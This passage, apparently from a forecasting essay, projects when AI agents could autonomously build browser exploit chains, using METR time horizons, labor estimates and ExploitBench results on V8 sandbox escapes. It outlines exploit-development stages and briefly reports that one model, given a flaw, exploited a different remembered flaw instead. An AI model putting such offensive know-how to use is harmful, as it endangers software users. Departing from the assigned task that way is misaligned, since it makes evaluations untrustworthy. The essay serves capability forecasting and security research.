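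Work on a successful exploit can still be wasted. Beterke (2018), in *Big Game Fuzzing Pwn2Own Safari T2*, reports that a team preparing to attack Safari lost its first vulnerability five minutes after completing the exploit and had to find a replacement quickly.

METR's method counts only the hours spent on successful attempts, including any dead ends on the way to a working chain. It would therefore include STAR Labs' three weeks but exclude months spent on a browser that never yielded a usable flaw, even though an attacker would have to budget for those months.

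METR's geometric mean also gives less weight to very long efforts. If one team took one month to build a chain and another took nine, the ordinary average would be five months and the geometric mean three. An expert who remembers a few very long projects when asked for a typical time could easily give a figure that is too high for METR's purposes.

### A first success or a dependable exploit

Project Zero's three weeks on the second link produced only a basic proof of concept. Making an exploit reliable can take much more work. RET2 built a test rig that ran its exploit repeatedly and logged the failures, so that the team could fix the most common ones. At the contest, the chain still failed to work within the three permitted attempts. It succeeded shortly afterwards, too late to count.

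None of these accounts separates out the hours spent on reliability, so every estimate here is closer to the labor needed for a first success, which suits a forecast of the first autonomous chain.

The success rate in a task horizon is how often an agent manages to build the exploit, which is easy to confuse with how reliably the finished exploit works. That exploit might work nearly every time or one time in a hundred, depending on what the task required. Making an exploit dependable takes extra labor, which has to be added to the labor estimate because replacing the 50% horizon with the 80% horizon doesn't account for it.

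### Newcomers and specialists

The people who build exploit chains have often studied one browser or operating system for years. Some of the world's best vulnerability researchers put in Project Zero's 440 hours, whereas METR measures tasks by how long they would take a newcomer. A forecaster therefore has to convert the 440 hours into the time a newcomer would need.

One way to estimate the labor is to multiply the hours by 5 to 18, since METR's contractors took that many times as long as regular maintainers. This turns 440 hours into 2,200 to 7,900 hours. The middle of XBOW's range, about 5,200 hours, becomes 26,000 to 94,000 hours, or 12 to 45 years of one person's work.

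Those last numbers are hard to believe, and multiplication is probably the wrong method for such a long job. The maintainers' issues were small, and most of a newcomer's extra time on a small fix goes into learning how the software works, which they only have to do once. On a thousand-hour job, the newcomer would be slow for the first few months and then much closer to a specialist's speed. It makes more sense to add a learning period to the specialist's time than to multiply all of it by a constant.

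RET2's chain comes closest to testing this. The team members were experts in exploitation but had almost no experience with Safari or macOS, so they closely match METR's combination of general skill and no knowledge of the project. They started with about three million lines of browser code and narrowed their study to about 70,000. They produced a working chain, so unfamiliarity with a target doesn't necessarily add a decade. RET2 did not publish its total hours. The best available substitute is Gaasedelen's upper range for new targets, which is three and a half to six months, or 600 to 1,040 hours per person.

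Some of what a specialist knows also carries over from one target to the next. Gaasedelen's co-presenter described a Safari exploit challenge she solved at another contest, in a part of the browser she had never examined. She had read every public exploit she could find and recognised a similar flaw. An AI model has probably been trained on most of the same material, so it may start with more relevant knowledge than a human newcomer. METR found that agents' success fitted the contractors' times in ordinary software maintenance, but this may not hold for a field with such a large public record.

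A rough allowance for learning is six months to a year, or about 1,000 to 2,100 hours. This is a guess, but it is more plausible than a factor of 18.

XBOW's figure is also hard to compare with METR's task times because it describes a team, while METR times one person. Four people can each specialise in a different layer of the browser. One person working alone would save some time on coordination but would have to learn every layer. Person-hours are the best common unit for these accounts, but they are not exactly what METR would record for a Chrome chain task.

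### Low, middle and high estimates

- The low estimate is 450 hours, or about 11 weeks of one person's work. It is Project Zero's exploit work on the Pixel 9, slightly rounded up, and VUPEN's 480 hours are close to it. It assumes specialists, a chain of two links, flaws already in hand and some defences that don't work. It suits a forecast about an agent that receives the vulnerabilities at the start.
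- The middle estimate is 1,200 hours, or about seven months. It takes Project Zero's chain and adds the search, the preparation and the time that working defences would have cost. Two people working for three and a half months, the shorter of Gaasedelen's times for a difficult new target, would spend the same number of hours. This is the best default for a chain that starts from nothing, though it is still a specialist's time. With the allowance for learning, it becomes 2,200 to 3,300 hours.
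- The high estimate is 5,200 hours, or about two and a half years. It is the midpoint of XBOW's range and describes a three-link chain against one of the best-defended browsers. As a figure for specialists it is probably too high, given XBOW's interest in it and the lack of any breakdown. It is more believable as the time a skilled newcomer would need to break Chrome alone, which is also the time that METR's clock would measure.

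## Projecting when the horizon reaches the length of a chain

Given a starting horizon, a doubling time and a labor estimate, a projected date takes one line of arithmetic. If the horizon is H today and doubles every D months, then after t months it is H × 2^(t/D). Setting this equal to the labor L and solving for t gives the crossing formula:

months to cross = D × log₂(L/H)

The logarithm is the number of doublings. A 160-hour job is ten times as long as a 16-hour horizon, so the horizon has to double about 3.3 times.

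### Dates from April 2026

The main projection below starts from a 16-hour horizon in April 2026, METR's minimum figure for Mythos Preview, and doubles it every 4.3 months, close to METR's estimate for the period since 2023. Because it starts in April, its dates can be tested against chains built later in 2026. The 6.5-month column uses a doubling time close to the slower long-run rate. The last column uses METR's November figures, a 40-hour horizon and a 3.6-month doubling time.

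| Labor in hours | Doublings from 16 hours | From April 2026, 4.3-month doubling | From April 2026, 6.5-month doubling | From November 2026, 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (one working week) | 1.3 | 5.7 months: October 2026 | 8.6 months: January 2027 | Already reached |
| 160 (four weeks) | 3.3 | 14.3 months: June 2027 | 21.6 months: February 2028 | 7.2 months: June 2027 |
| 450 (low estimate) | 4.8 | 20.7 months: January 2028 | 31.3 months: November 2028 | 12.6 months: December 2027 |
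| 1,200 (middle estimate) | 6.2 | 26.8 months: July 2028 | 40.5 months: August 2029 | 17.7 months: May 2028 |
| 4,160 (four people, six months) | 8.0 | 34.5 months: March 2029 | 52.1 months: August 2030 | 24.1 months: November 2028 |
| 6,240 (four people, nine months) | 8.6 | 37.0 months: May 2029 | 55.9 months: December 2030 | 26.2 months: January 2029 |

The months named are only the results of the arithmetic, because the inputs are far too uncertain to predict a specific month. The projected dates for long jobs are also close together. XBOW's nine-month figure represents 50% more work than its six-month figure, but its projected date is only two and a half months later.

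The 40-hour row can already be checked. The April projection gave 51 hours for late November, when Faisal reported a horizon of about one working week, so the projection was slightly too fast. The April and November columns never differ by more than about four months.

All these dates are for 50% success. If the 80% horizon is about an eighth of the 50% horizon, it must double three more times to reach the same length. That adds almost 20 months at the slower rate and 13 at the faster one, which moves the 4,160-hour chain from March 2029 to March 2030.

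Predicted success rises gradually and reaches 50% at the crossing date. A ratio of one eighth corresponds to a steepness b of about 0.67 in METR's success curve, which means an agent succeeds 20% of the time when its horizon is three doublings short of the task's length. For the 4,160-hour chain, predicted success would rise from 20% in February 2028 to 80% in March 2030. The same curve gives Mythos Preview a 2% chance of completing that chain in April 2026, but this estimate is too far outside the data to mean much.

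### Which input matters most

An error of a given factor in the labor estimate moves the projected date by a fixed number of doublings. If the estimate is ten times too high, the date is 3.3 doublings too late, or about 14 months at the faster rate and 22 at the slower one. If the starting horizon is ten times too high, the date is too early by the same amount, because the formula uses only the ratio of labor to horizon.

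An error in the doubling time, by contrast, changes the whole interval in proportion. Lengthening the doubling time from 4.3 to 6.5 months delays the projected date by three months for a 40-hour task and by almost 18 months for a 4,160-hour one. The slower doubling time therefore causes a longer delay than a tenfold labor error only for tasks of more than about 1,400 hours.

| Change to the 4,160-hour projection | Shift | New date |
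|---|---|---|
| None | None | March 2029 |
| Labor ten times smaller | 14 months earlier | December 2027 |
| Starting horizon 2.3 times longer | 5 months earlier | September 2028 |
| Starting horizon 2.3 times shorter | 5 months later | August 2029 |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 13 months later | March 2030 |
| Doubling every 6.5 months | 18 months later | August 2030 |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 6 months earlier | September 2028 |
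| Doubling every 2.15 months (twice as fast) | 17 months earlier | September 2027 |

The factor of 2.3 comes from ErnestScribbler, whose checks changed the doubling time by less than 10%, or about three and a half months of waiting for this chain. Those checks test how well we can measure past growth, but future growth may be different, and the rate has already changed a good deal. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. With the same chain and starting horizon, those rates give waits of 55, 49 and 36 months.

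### The case for a faster trend

The best evidence of a speed-up comes from inside one company, Anthropic. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 people and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3.

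The published part of the case depends mostly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. METR found that this score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been understated, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

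To use these factors in a projection, we have to assume that a point on the index always corresponds to the same number of horizon doublings. On that assumption, doubling the April pace moves the projected date for the 4,160-hour chain from March 2029 to September 2027, and multiplying it by 1.4 moves the date to May 2028.

However, METR's horizon measurements show a much smaller change, with a doubling time of 3.6 months rather than 4.3, or about 1.2 times as fast. One likely reason is that Kinniment and colleagues evaluated public models, whereas the Anthropic assessment also covered unreleased ones. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that results for the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying rate, but argues that results for the internal models rule this out.

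A single jump in the starting horizon brings every forecast date forward by the same amount (about nine months for a fourfold jump), while faster growth brings the dates for the longest chains forward the most.

Whether a faster rate would last depends on its cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions cover the details of bottlenecks and the estimates of algorithmic progress, which an outsider would most need to judge whether the pace can continue.

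In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI help it would take to double the pace of capabilities progress. Capabilities depend on computing power multiplied by the quality of algorithms, so if only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor increases, labor has to grow by the square of the speed-up, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times because the easiest ideas have already been found, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

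That last adjustment is also the main reason to doubt that the acceleration will compound. Each new idea takes more work to find than the last, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the doubled pace. The doubling time will keep shrinking only if that contribution grows faster than ideas get harder to find.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that it will. They estimate that AI is speeding up progress 1.7 times. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large in November 2026. They now forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If they are right, a projection with a constant doubling time puts the longest chains far too late. But they say METR's assessment was the biggest single reason they changed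 their minds, and Cotra is interpreting the same assessment, so their agreement with Cotra adds little independent evidence.

Horizons could also accelerate because longer jobs are easier to divide. In March 2026, Cotra pointed out that a month of software work usually splits into parts that different people can do, while an hour of debugging does not. If so, agents that can manage a week or two of work might handle much longer projects without a matching gain in ability, and the horizon, which is measured by how long the work would take one person, would rise sharply. Cotra guessed that it would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026. The published figure in November was about 40 hours. Cotra's January forecast was too low, and the March revision, made after one strong result from Opus 4.6, looks too high, which is a good reason not to estimate a doubling time from a single new model.

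### The case for a slower trend

Much of the recent growth came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found clear acceleration in several measures around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and these models depend heavily on reinforcement learning. At first, reinforcement learning used only a small share of a company's training compute, so a company could increase it many times over without greatly increasing total compute. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the total. Some forecasters therefore expected the horizon to return to doubling every seven months during 2026 or 2027. At that rate, a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 would reach 4,160 hours in October 2030.

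The slowdown hasn't appeared in METR's data so far. It could still come, but METR's finding about Anthropic weakens the argument for it, because research done by AI would produce progress that doesn't depend on reinforcement learning taking a larger share of compute.

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result, and Newsroom America reports that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A computer can check a finished exploit quickly, but an agent that spends months on each chain would finish very few to learn from. Training on shorter exploit tasks would help only if the skill carries over to long ones.

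The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work is a further reason for caution. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the horizons on real work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did.

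Applying the whole 33-fold discount would add five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's November rate. The full discount is probably too large for exploits, which have a clearer test of success than most work employees hand to a model. Part of the gap may also arise because the horizons were inferred from index scores instead of measured.

Epoch AI's own tests support the same conclusion, though. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave real work tasks from Epoch to six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch index. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

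For now, METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is the best central estimate, since it comes from measured horizons and already includes some of the acceleration. Halving it to reflect the Anthropic result would count part of that acceleration twice. A range of 2.5 to 6.5 months allows for considerable further acceleration or a return to roughly the old pace. Starting from 40 hours in November, the horizon would reach the length of a 1,200-hour chain between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for errors in the labor estimate or the starting horizon.

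### Far beyond the longest measured task

Going from 16 hours to 4,160 takes eight doublings, and seven of them lie beyond the 30-hour limit of METR's original suite. Small changes in the doubling time are hard to detect early but have large effects later. If the next doubling takes 4.3 months and each one after that takes 10% longer than the one before, eight doublings take 49 months. If each instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is about 24 months. After the first two doublings, the two paths differ by less than a month, which is too little to detect with horizons as uncertain as METR's.

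Similarly, an exponential's good fit so far can't show that growth will continue for another eight doublings. METR uses an exponential because it fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR has seen no sign of levelling-off, but the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential. It warns that with an S-curve fitted to early data, tiny differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings.

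Even if the horizon keeps doubling on schedule, some doublings may be harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian found an easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, but growth was faster after it. According to Understanding AI's figures, the horizon rose from 4 minutes to 40 between March 2023 and December 2024, doubling about every six months. It then doubled about every three and a half months to reach Opus 4.6's 12 hours. The recent trend is therefore probably a real gain in ability rather than an effect of the easy stretch. No one knows whether another easy stretch, or an unusually hard one, lies between 40 hours and 4,000.

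Timing a 4,160-hour task in METR's usual way would be very expensive, because METR would need to pay several people to work on the same job for two years each, and some would fail. The human completion time for any chain this long will therefore remain an estimate. Projections of up to 160 hours are reasonable forecasts, since they extend the measured trend by only a couple of doublings from the November figure. The 2029 dates for XBOW's chain assume steady growth, and an error of two years in either direction would not be surprising.

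## Judging whether exploit work breaks into checkpoints

The projected dates so far assume that an agent must complete an exploit chain in a single attempt. If the work has checkpoints, the agent's horizon only has to match the longest stretch between them. A 160-hour job that splits into ten equal pieces would need a 16-hour horizon, which Claude Mythos Preview already had in April 2026. Without checkpoints, the same job would need a 160-hour horizon, which is projected for June 2027.

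An intermediate result shortens the horizon needed only if it meets three conditions:

- The agent can verify it cheaply. Otherwise errors slip through and spoil the work that builds on them.
- The agent can save it and hand it on, so that a fresh attempt can start from it.
- Later work seldom forces anyone to redo it.

Exploit work meets these conditions unevenly. A program that triggers a flaw is easy to check, because it either triggers the flaw or doesn't, and easy to save, because it is a file. Knowledge of the target is harder to check. When RET2 narrowed three million lines of browser code to 70,000, the team could not have tested whether it had kept the right ones. Knowledge is also harder to hand on, because an agent's notes can carry a mistake forward. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) found that agents achieved a capability less often after they had judged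 it impossible in a summary. Teams may also have to redo work. They often learn whether a flaw is exploitable only by trying to exploit it, and if the attempt fails late, they have to go back and look for another flaw.

### The arithmetic of splitting and retrying

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed the simplest model of long tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* An agent in this model is equally likely to fail in every minute of human work that a task contains, much as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in every minute. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life:

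p = (1/2)^(L/H)

As before, L is the task's length and H is the 50% horizon. An agent's chance of success halves with each H of work, so it is 50% for a task of length H and 25% for one twice as long. For a 160-hour task and a 16-hour horizon, L/H is 10, and the chance of success is about 0.1%.

Cutting the task into ten 16-hour pieces does not by itself make the agent more likely to succeed. With a 50% chance of passing each piece and one try at each, the agent still has a 0.1% chance of passing all ten. Under Ord's model, this chance is the same however finely we divide the work.

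The benefit comes from retries. With five tries at each piece, the agent fails all five only one time in 32, so it completes all ten pieces with probability (31/32)^10, or about 73%. This takes fewer than 20 attempts at pieces on average, about as much work as two full-length attempts. With five tries at the whole task instead, the agent would succeed only 0.5% of the time.

The 73% depends on all three conditions holding perfectly and on the pieces being equal. Small departures are expensive:

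| Ten pieces, five tries each | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| All conditions hold | 73% |
| The check wrongly accepts one failed attempt in ten | 32% |
| Each of the nine handovers has a 10% chance of ruining the earlier work, with no restart | 28% |
| One piece takes 70 hours and the other nine take 10 hours each | 21% |

In the last row, the nine short pieces are almost certain to succeed, and nearly all the risk comes from the 70-hour one. A forecaster therefore needs to know how long the hardest uninterrupted stretch is, and the number of checkpoints is a poor guide to that.

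### Why the success curves disagree

METR's logistic curve predicts a much higher success rate for the unbroken attempt. If the 80% horizon is an eighth of the 50% horizon, the steepness b is 2/3. The 160-hour task is ten times the 50% horizon, and 10^(2/3) is about 4.6, so the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + 4.6), or 18%. That is about 180 times Ord's figure, although both curves give 50% for a 16-hour task.

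Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve that adds one parameter, k:

p = (1/2)^((L/H)^k)

This is Ord's original model when k is 1. If k is below 1, the failure rate appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6. At that value, the 160-hour task has about a 6% chance of success.

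| Curve | 160-hour task, 16-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| Ord's constant failure rate | 0.1% |
| Hamilton's curve with k at 0.6 | 6% |
| METR's logistic curve with b at 2/3 | 18% |

The constant rate is the easiest of the three to reject for recent models. It implies an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but for Claude Opus 4.6 the ratio was about a tenth. Choosing between the other two is harder. Hamilton found that METR's curve fitted slightly better, while Ord leaned towards Hamilton's because it seemed more plausible in advance. Ord also concluded that nobody knows which is right for tasks much longer or shorter than the horizon, and forecasts about exploit chains concern the much longer ones.

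A shallow curve could mean that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, but it could also arise because some tasks suit an agent much better than others of the same length. Zhao proves that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce METR's curve exactly whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon.

Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout each task but differs between tasks. On half of all tasks it gets through 16 hours of work 90% of the time, and on the other half 10% of the time, so it averages 50% on 16-hour tasks. At 160 hours it succeeds on 35% of the first half (0.9^10) and almost none of the second, for an average of 17%, which nearly matches METR's 18%.

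With ten checkpoints and five tries at each, this agent would finish nearly all the tasks that suit it and almost none of the others. Its overall success rate would rise from 17% to 50%, short of the 73% in the simple calculation. A forecast about exploit chains therefore depends heavily on whether exploit work suits the agent.

If agents did become less likely to fail as they went on, checkpoints could do some harm, because each fresh attempt at a piece would begin in the risky early period. Zhao has some evidence against such a fall in the failure rate, from a task in which a model works through a chain of small sums. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those steps were the whole task, but in only 573 when they were the first half of a 48-step task. It also failed far more often in the second half of the long task than in the first. A second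 small model showed an even larger drop on the first 24 steps.

Most of the drop for Qwen3-8B seems to come from the longer input. If this carries over to exploit work, an agent should do better on a piece of that work when it is given as a separate job than when it is part of a long project. But sums are very different from exploits, and both models are much weaker than the ones that build exploits.

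### Why a second try is worth less than the first

The 73% figure is calculated as if each try were independent, but the outcomes of real retries are correlated. Among METR's tasks near GPT-5's horizon length, the model always failed about a third, always succeeded on about a third and was inconsistent on the rest.

Suppose pieces of exploit work fall into the same three groups, and the agent has a 50% chance on each try at an inconsistent piece. If each of the ten pieces belongs to a random group, an agent with five tries per piece has a 1.5% chance of finishing them all. Unlimited tries would raise this only to 1.7%, because the agent will nearly always be unable to do at least one of the ten. If all ten pieces belong to the same group, because they concern the same target and need the same skills, the chance with five tries per piece is 58%. A real chain probably falls between these two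 cases.

More effort may not get an agent past a step where it is stuck. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) describes a rerun of five Windows tasks that agents had failed despite working hard on them. In the rerun, agents could take up to 600 actions and had instructions to persist. They solved one task, at action 317, and failed the other four again. The sample is tiny and deliberately chosen, but the result fits the pattern in METR's data.

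Good defences also make retries fail together. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes logs in which the AI repeatedly tried to escape the sandbox by a route that an earlier redesign of the browser had closed. Repeating attempts along a closed route does not improve the chance of success. The attacker needs a different flaw or route, so retries help most when they include such a change.

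### How far agents get through one link

The three conditions are easiest to test on a single link. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far AI models get from a known flaw towards a complete exploit, using 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The agent receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, but no example exploit. V8's normal defences stay on, including an inner sandbox that separates the memory holding a page's data from the rest of the process. These flaws are serious targets, since Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any of them.

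An automatic grader checks for 16 capabilities in five tiers. Each model had three runs at every flaw, with up to 300 turns per run. A turn is one round of thinking and one action. A flaw counts towards a tier if any of the three runs reached that tier.

| Tier, from lowest to highest | Mythos Preview | Chance given the tier before | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
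| Runs the flawed code | 41 | 100% | 41 | 40 | 41 | 40 |
| Triggers the flaw | 37 | 90% | 27 | 23 | 24 | 5 |
| Controls memory inside the inner sandbox | 35 | 95% | 13 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Reaches memory outside the inner sandbox | 21 | 60% | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs the attacker's own code | 18 | 86% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, fully exploited 18 flaws. The eight public models stalled at two points, gaining control of memory and escaping the inner sandbox. Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.7 and GLM 5.1 triggered only 5 to 16 of the flaws, and of these four models only GLM 5.1 gained control of memory, on three flaws. Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained control of memory on 10 to 16 flaws, but only GPT-5.5 got past the inner sandbox, on two flaws. It took control of the program on one, and it fully exploited that flaw when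 it ran inside OpenAI's own coding tool.

Lee and Brumley describe the step out of the inner sandbox as practically certain for Mythos Preview. But they count only the 21 flaws on which it got out, so the result is true by definition. Based on their totals, the rate is 21 out of 35, or 60%.

Two of the three conditions look good on this benchmark. The agent can submit its work to the grader as often as it likes, usually gets an answer within seconds, and keeps the credit for any capability it has shown. Its progress consists mostly of code, which is easy to save. (The credit can come from separate submissions, so a list of credited capabilities doesn't prove that they work together. Full success does, because one program has to go all the way.)

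Exploit development meets the condition about redoing work less well. On 14 flaws, Mythos Preview gained verified control of memory but got no further in any of its three runs. An attacker stuck there would have to start again with another flaw.

Intermediate progress can be misleading. In a second set of runs, Lee and Brumley added prompts that encouraged the models to submit partial work and keep going. With these prompts, Mythos Preview escaped the inner sandbox on 27 flaws instead of 21, but completed only 16 exploits instead of 18. The drop in exploits is small enough to be chance, but reaching the second-highest tier on six more flaws did not increase the number of exploits.

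Retries also helped little on this benchmark. Mythos Preview controlled memory inside the inner sandbox in 99 of its 123 runs, or 80%. If each run had independently had an 80% chance of success, three tries per flaw would have produced at least one success on nearly all 41 flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded on 35, barely more than the 33 expected if the three runs on each flaw had either all succeeded or all failed.

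Retries helped more at the harder step, escaping the inner sandbox, which a third of runs managed. At that rate, the runs would have covered about 29 flaws if tries were independent, and about 14 if every try at a given flaw had the same result. The actual number was 21, so two extra tries brought about half the benefit that independent tries would have. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding the three coached runs raised the number of full successes only from 18 to 21. An uncoached run cost about $200 on average, so money was probably not the main obstacle to trying again.

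Later steps took more work. On the flaws that Mythos Preview fully exploited, it usually controlled memory inside the inner sandbox by about turn 60 and finished between turns 110 and 200. Averaged over all runs that reached each tier, it first ran the flawed code at turn 63, controlled memory at turn 139, and got out of the inner sandbox at turn 206.

Lee and Brumley say that each step takes roughly ten times as many turns as the one before, but the gaps between these averages are only 76 and 67 turns. The steps did lengthen in clock time: 17 minutes to trigger the flaw, 38 more to control memory, and another 48 to get out. The true growth is probably somewhat larger, because the later averages leave out every run that never got that far, and the 300-turn limit cut off the slowest runs.

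The public models did not usually fail by running out of turns either. Lee and Brumley infer that the models lacked the necessary reasoning ability, although Kang and colleagues got two open models to progress further by making them continue after they had stopped. The benchmark does not include a human time for each step, so we cannot tell whether the 60% step represents ten hours of expert work or a hundred. Comparing the results with the horizon requires that number.

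Scores have risen quickly since May 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a perfect score on the 41 flaws, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. OpenAI suspects the model remembered old flaws from its training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and exploited that instead. Switching flaws makes the measurement unreliable, but it is a sensible way for an attacker to get around a flaw that won't work.

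OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a replacement set of 20 newer V8 flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0% on this set and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%. Astra's drop from 100% on the original set to 39% suggests that memory helped it a lot on the original. Memory may have helped Mythos Preview too, in which case the step-by-step chances in the table are somewhat too high for unfamiliar flaws.

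Full success on ExploitBench is only one link in an exploit chain. Cheng and colleagues compare it to taking control of a single browser tab, after which an attacker would still have to escape the browser's outer sandbox. OpenAI adds that the test setup is not a full browser, and the benchmark also leaves out the search for flaws.

### The joins between links

Exploit developers can test the next link in a chain before the first one works. When Mozilla used Mythos Preview to look for ways out of Firefox's sandbox, it let the model assume that an attacker had already taken over the sandboxed process. The model could change Firefox's source code to simulate the attacker, as long as the changed code ran only inside the sandbox.

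This assumption makes the links much more independent. A team could have one agent work on the way into the confined process while another works on the way out. By METR's rule, work that splits so easily is not one long task, so the length of the chain would no longer be the sum of the lengths of its links. But the assumption also removes a real dependency from the test, and someone has to deal with it later.

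Mozilla says an attacker would have to combine these escapes with other exploits to compromise Firefox fully. It doesn't usually build exploits, and it rates a flaw's severity from the kind of crash it causes. Mythos Preview found 271 flaws for one Firefox release, according to Mozilla, which rated 180 of them high severity. But these are only possible starting points for links in an exploit chain, and few of them have been through the later steps that stopped most models on ExploitBench.

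Separate testing leaves several problems for whoever joins the links:

- The first link has to deliver everything that the second one assumes. Mozilla's test grants the attacker full control of the confined process, but a real first link might give only limited access to its memory. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview controlled memory inside the inner sandbox on 35 flaws and could run its own code on 18. For the other 17, a perfect second link would have had nothing to connect to.
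- The first exploit may leave the process damaged. A simulated takeover leaves it healthy, whereas a real one corrupts memory, and the process has to survive long enough for the second link to work.
- Both flaws have to exist in the same version of the software. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 alone, so a finished link can expire while an agent is still working on the next one.
- Unreliability multiplies. Three links that each work 80% of the time make a chain that works about half the time. A failed exploit often crashes its target, and as Cheng and colleagues note, a real attacker may get only one attempt.
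- Failures become harder to trace. A test of the whole chain shows that it failed, but not necessarily which link was at fault or whether each was sound and the join was not.

The last problem weakens quick verification when the agent most needs it. The agent can still check the finished chain quickly, but while building it, the agent gets less guidance than ExploitBench's grader provides within one link.

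Nobody has published how many hours it takes just to join the parts of an exploit chain. The nearest evidence concerns a change of target. OpenAI reports that Astra built a working browser chain in 29 hours, that experts then found the test version lacked some of the usual defences, and that Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the chain to the official release. Building the chain against weaker defences and repairing it later therefore added about 40% to Astra's working time, which is substantial but far less than starting again would have taken.

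### What checkpoints do to the projected date

In Project Zero's Pixel 9 chain, for example, the first link took about 320 of the 440 hours and the second took 120. A checkpoint between the links would cut the longest stretch without a checkpoint only from 440 hours to 320, less than half a doubling. Checkpoints inside the first link matter much more.

The dates below are extrapolated from METR's 40-hour horizon in November 2026, using its doubling time of 3.6 months. The split of hours within the link is an assumption, since Project Zero did not publish hours for each step.

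| Usable checkpoints | Longest stretch | Horizon reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 440 hours | December 2027 |
| Only between the two links | 320 hours | October 2027 |
| Also within the first link, where one step takes half the time | 160 hours | June 2027 |
| Also within the first link, in four equal steps of 80 hours | 120 hours (the second link) | May 2027 |

June 2027 is the most defensible of these dates for an agent that already knows the flaws when it starts. ExploitBench shows that useful checkpoints exist within a link, so the dates in the first two rows are probably too late. It also shows that one step was much harder for Mythos Preview than the others, which is evidence against dividing the work into four equal steps.

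The dates in the lower rows are also less certain than they look. They mark when an agent has a 50% chance of completing the longest stretch, but it must also complete all the others. Retries can make up for the lower overall odds if the agent sometimes manages to exploit the flaw, but if it never does, it needs a different flaw and has to start that part of the work over.

The same adjustment has a larger effect on the longest estimate. The horizon would reach XBOW's estimate of 5,200 hours for a Chrome chain at the end of 2028. If the work divided evenly into three links of four steps each, the longest stretch would be about 430 hours, and the horizon would reach that a year earlier, in December 2027. XBOW's estimate doesn't show that the work divides this way. If joining the three links takes a single stretch of more than 430 hours, the length of that stretch determines the date.

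## Checking whether agents can sustain long exploit work

Checkpoints bring the projected date forward only if a fresh attempt can resume the work without losing much. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 898 real flaws, describes exploitation as a task that requires "sustained progress over long horizons". If this is right, an agent may have to keep one line of reasoning going through most of a link in the chain, and saved files would be a poor substitute.

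### Why exploit work may resist division

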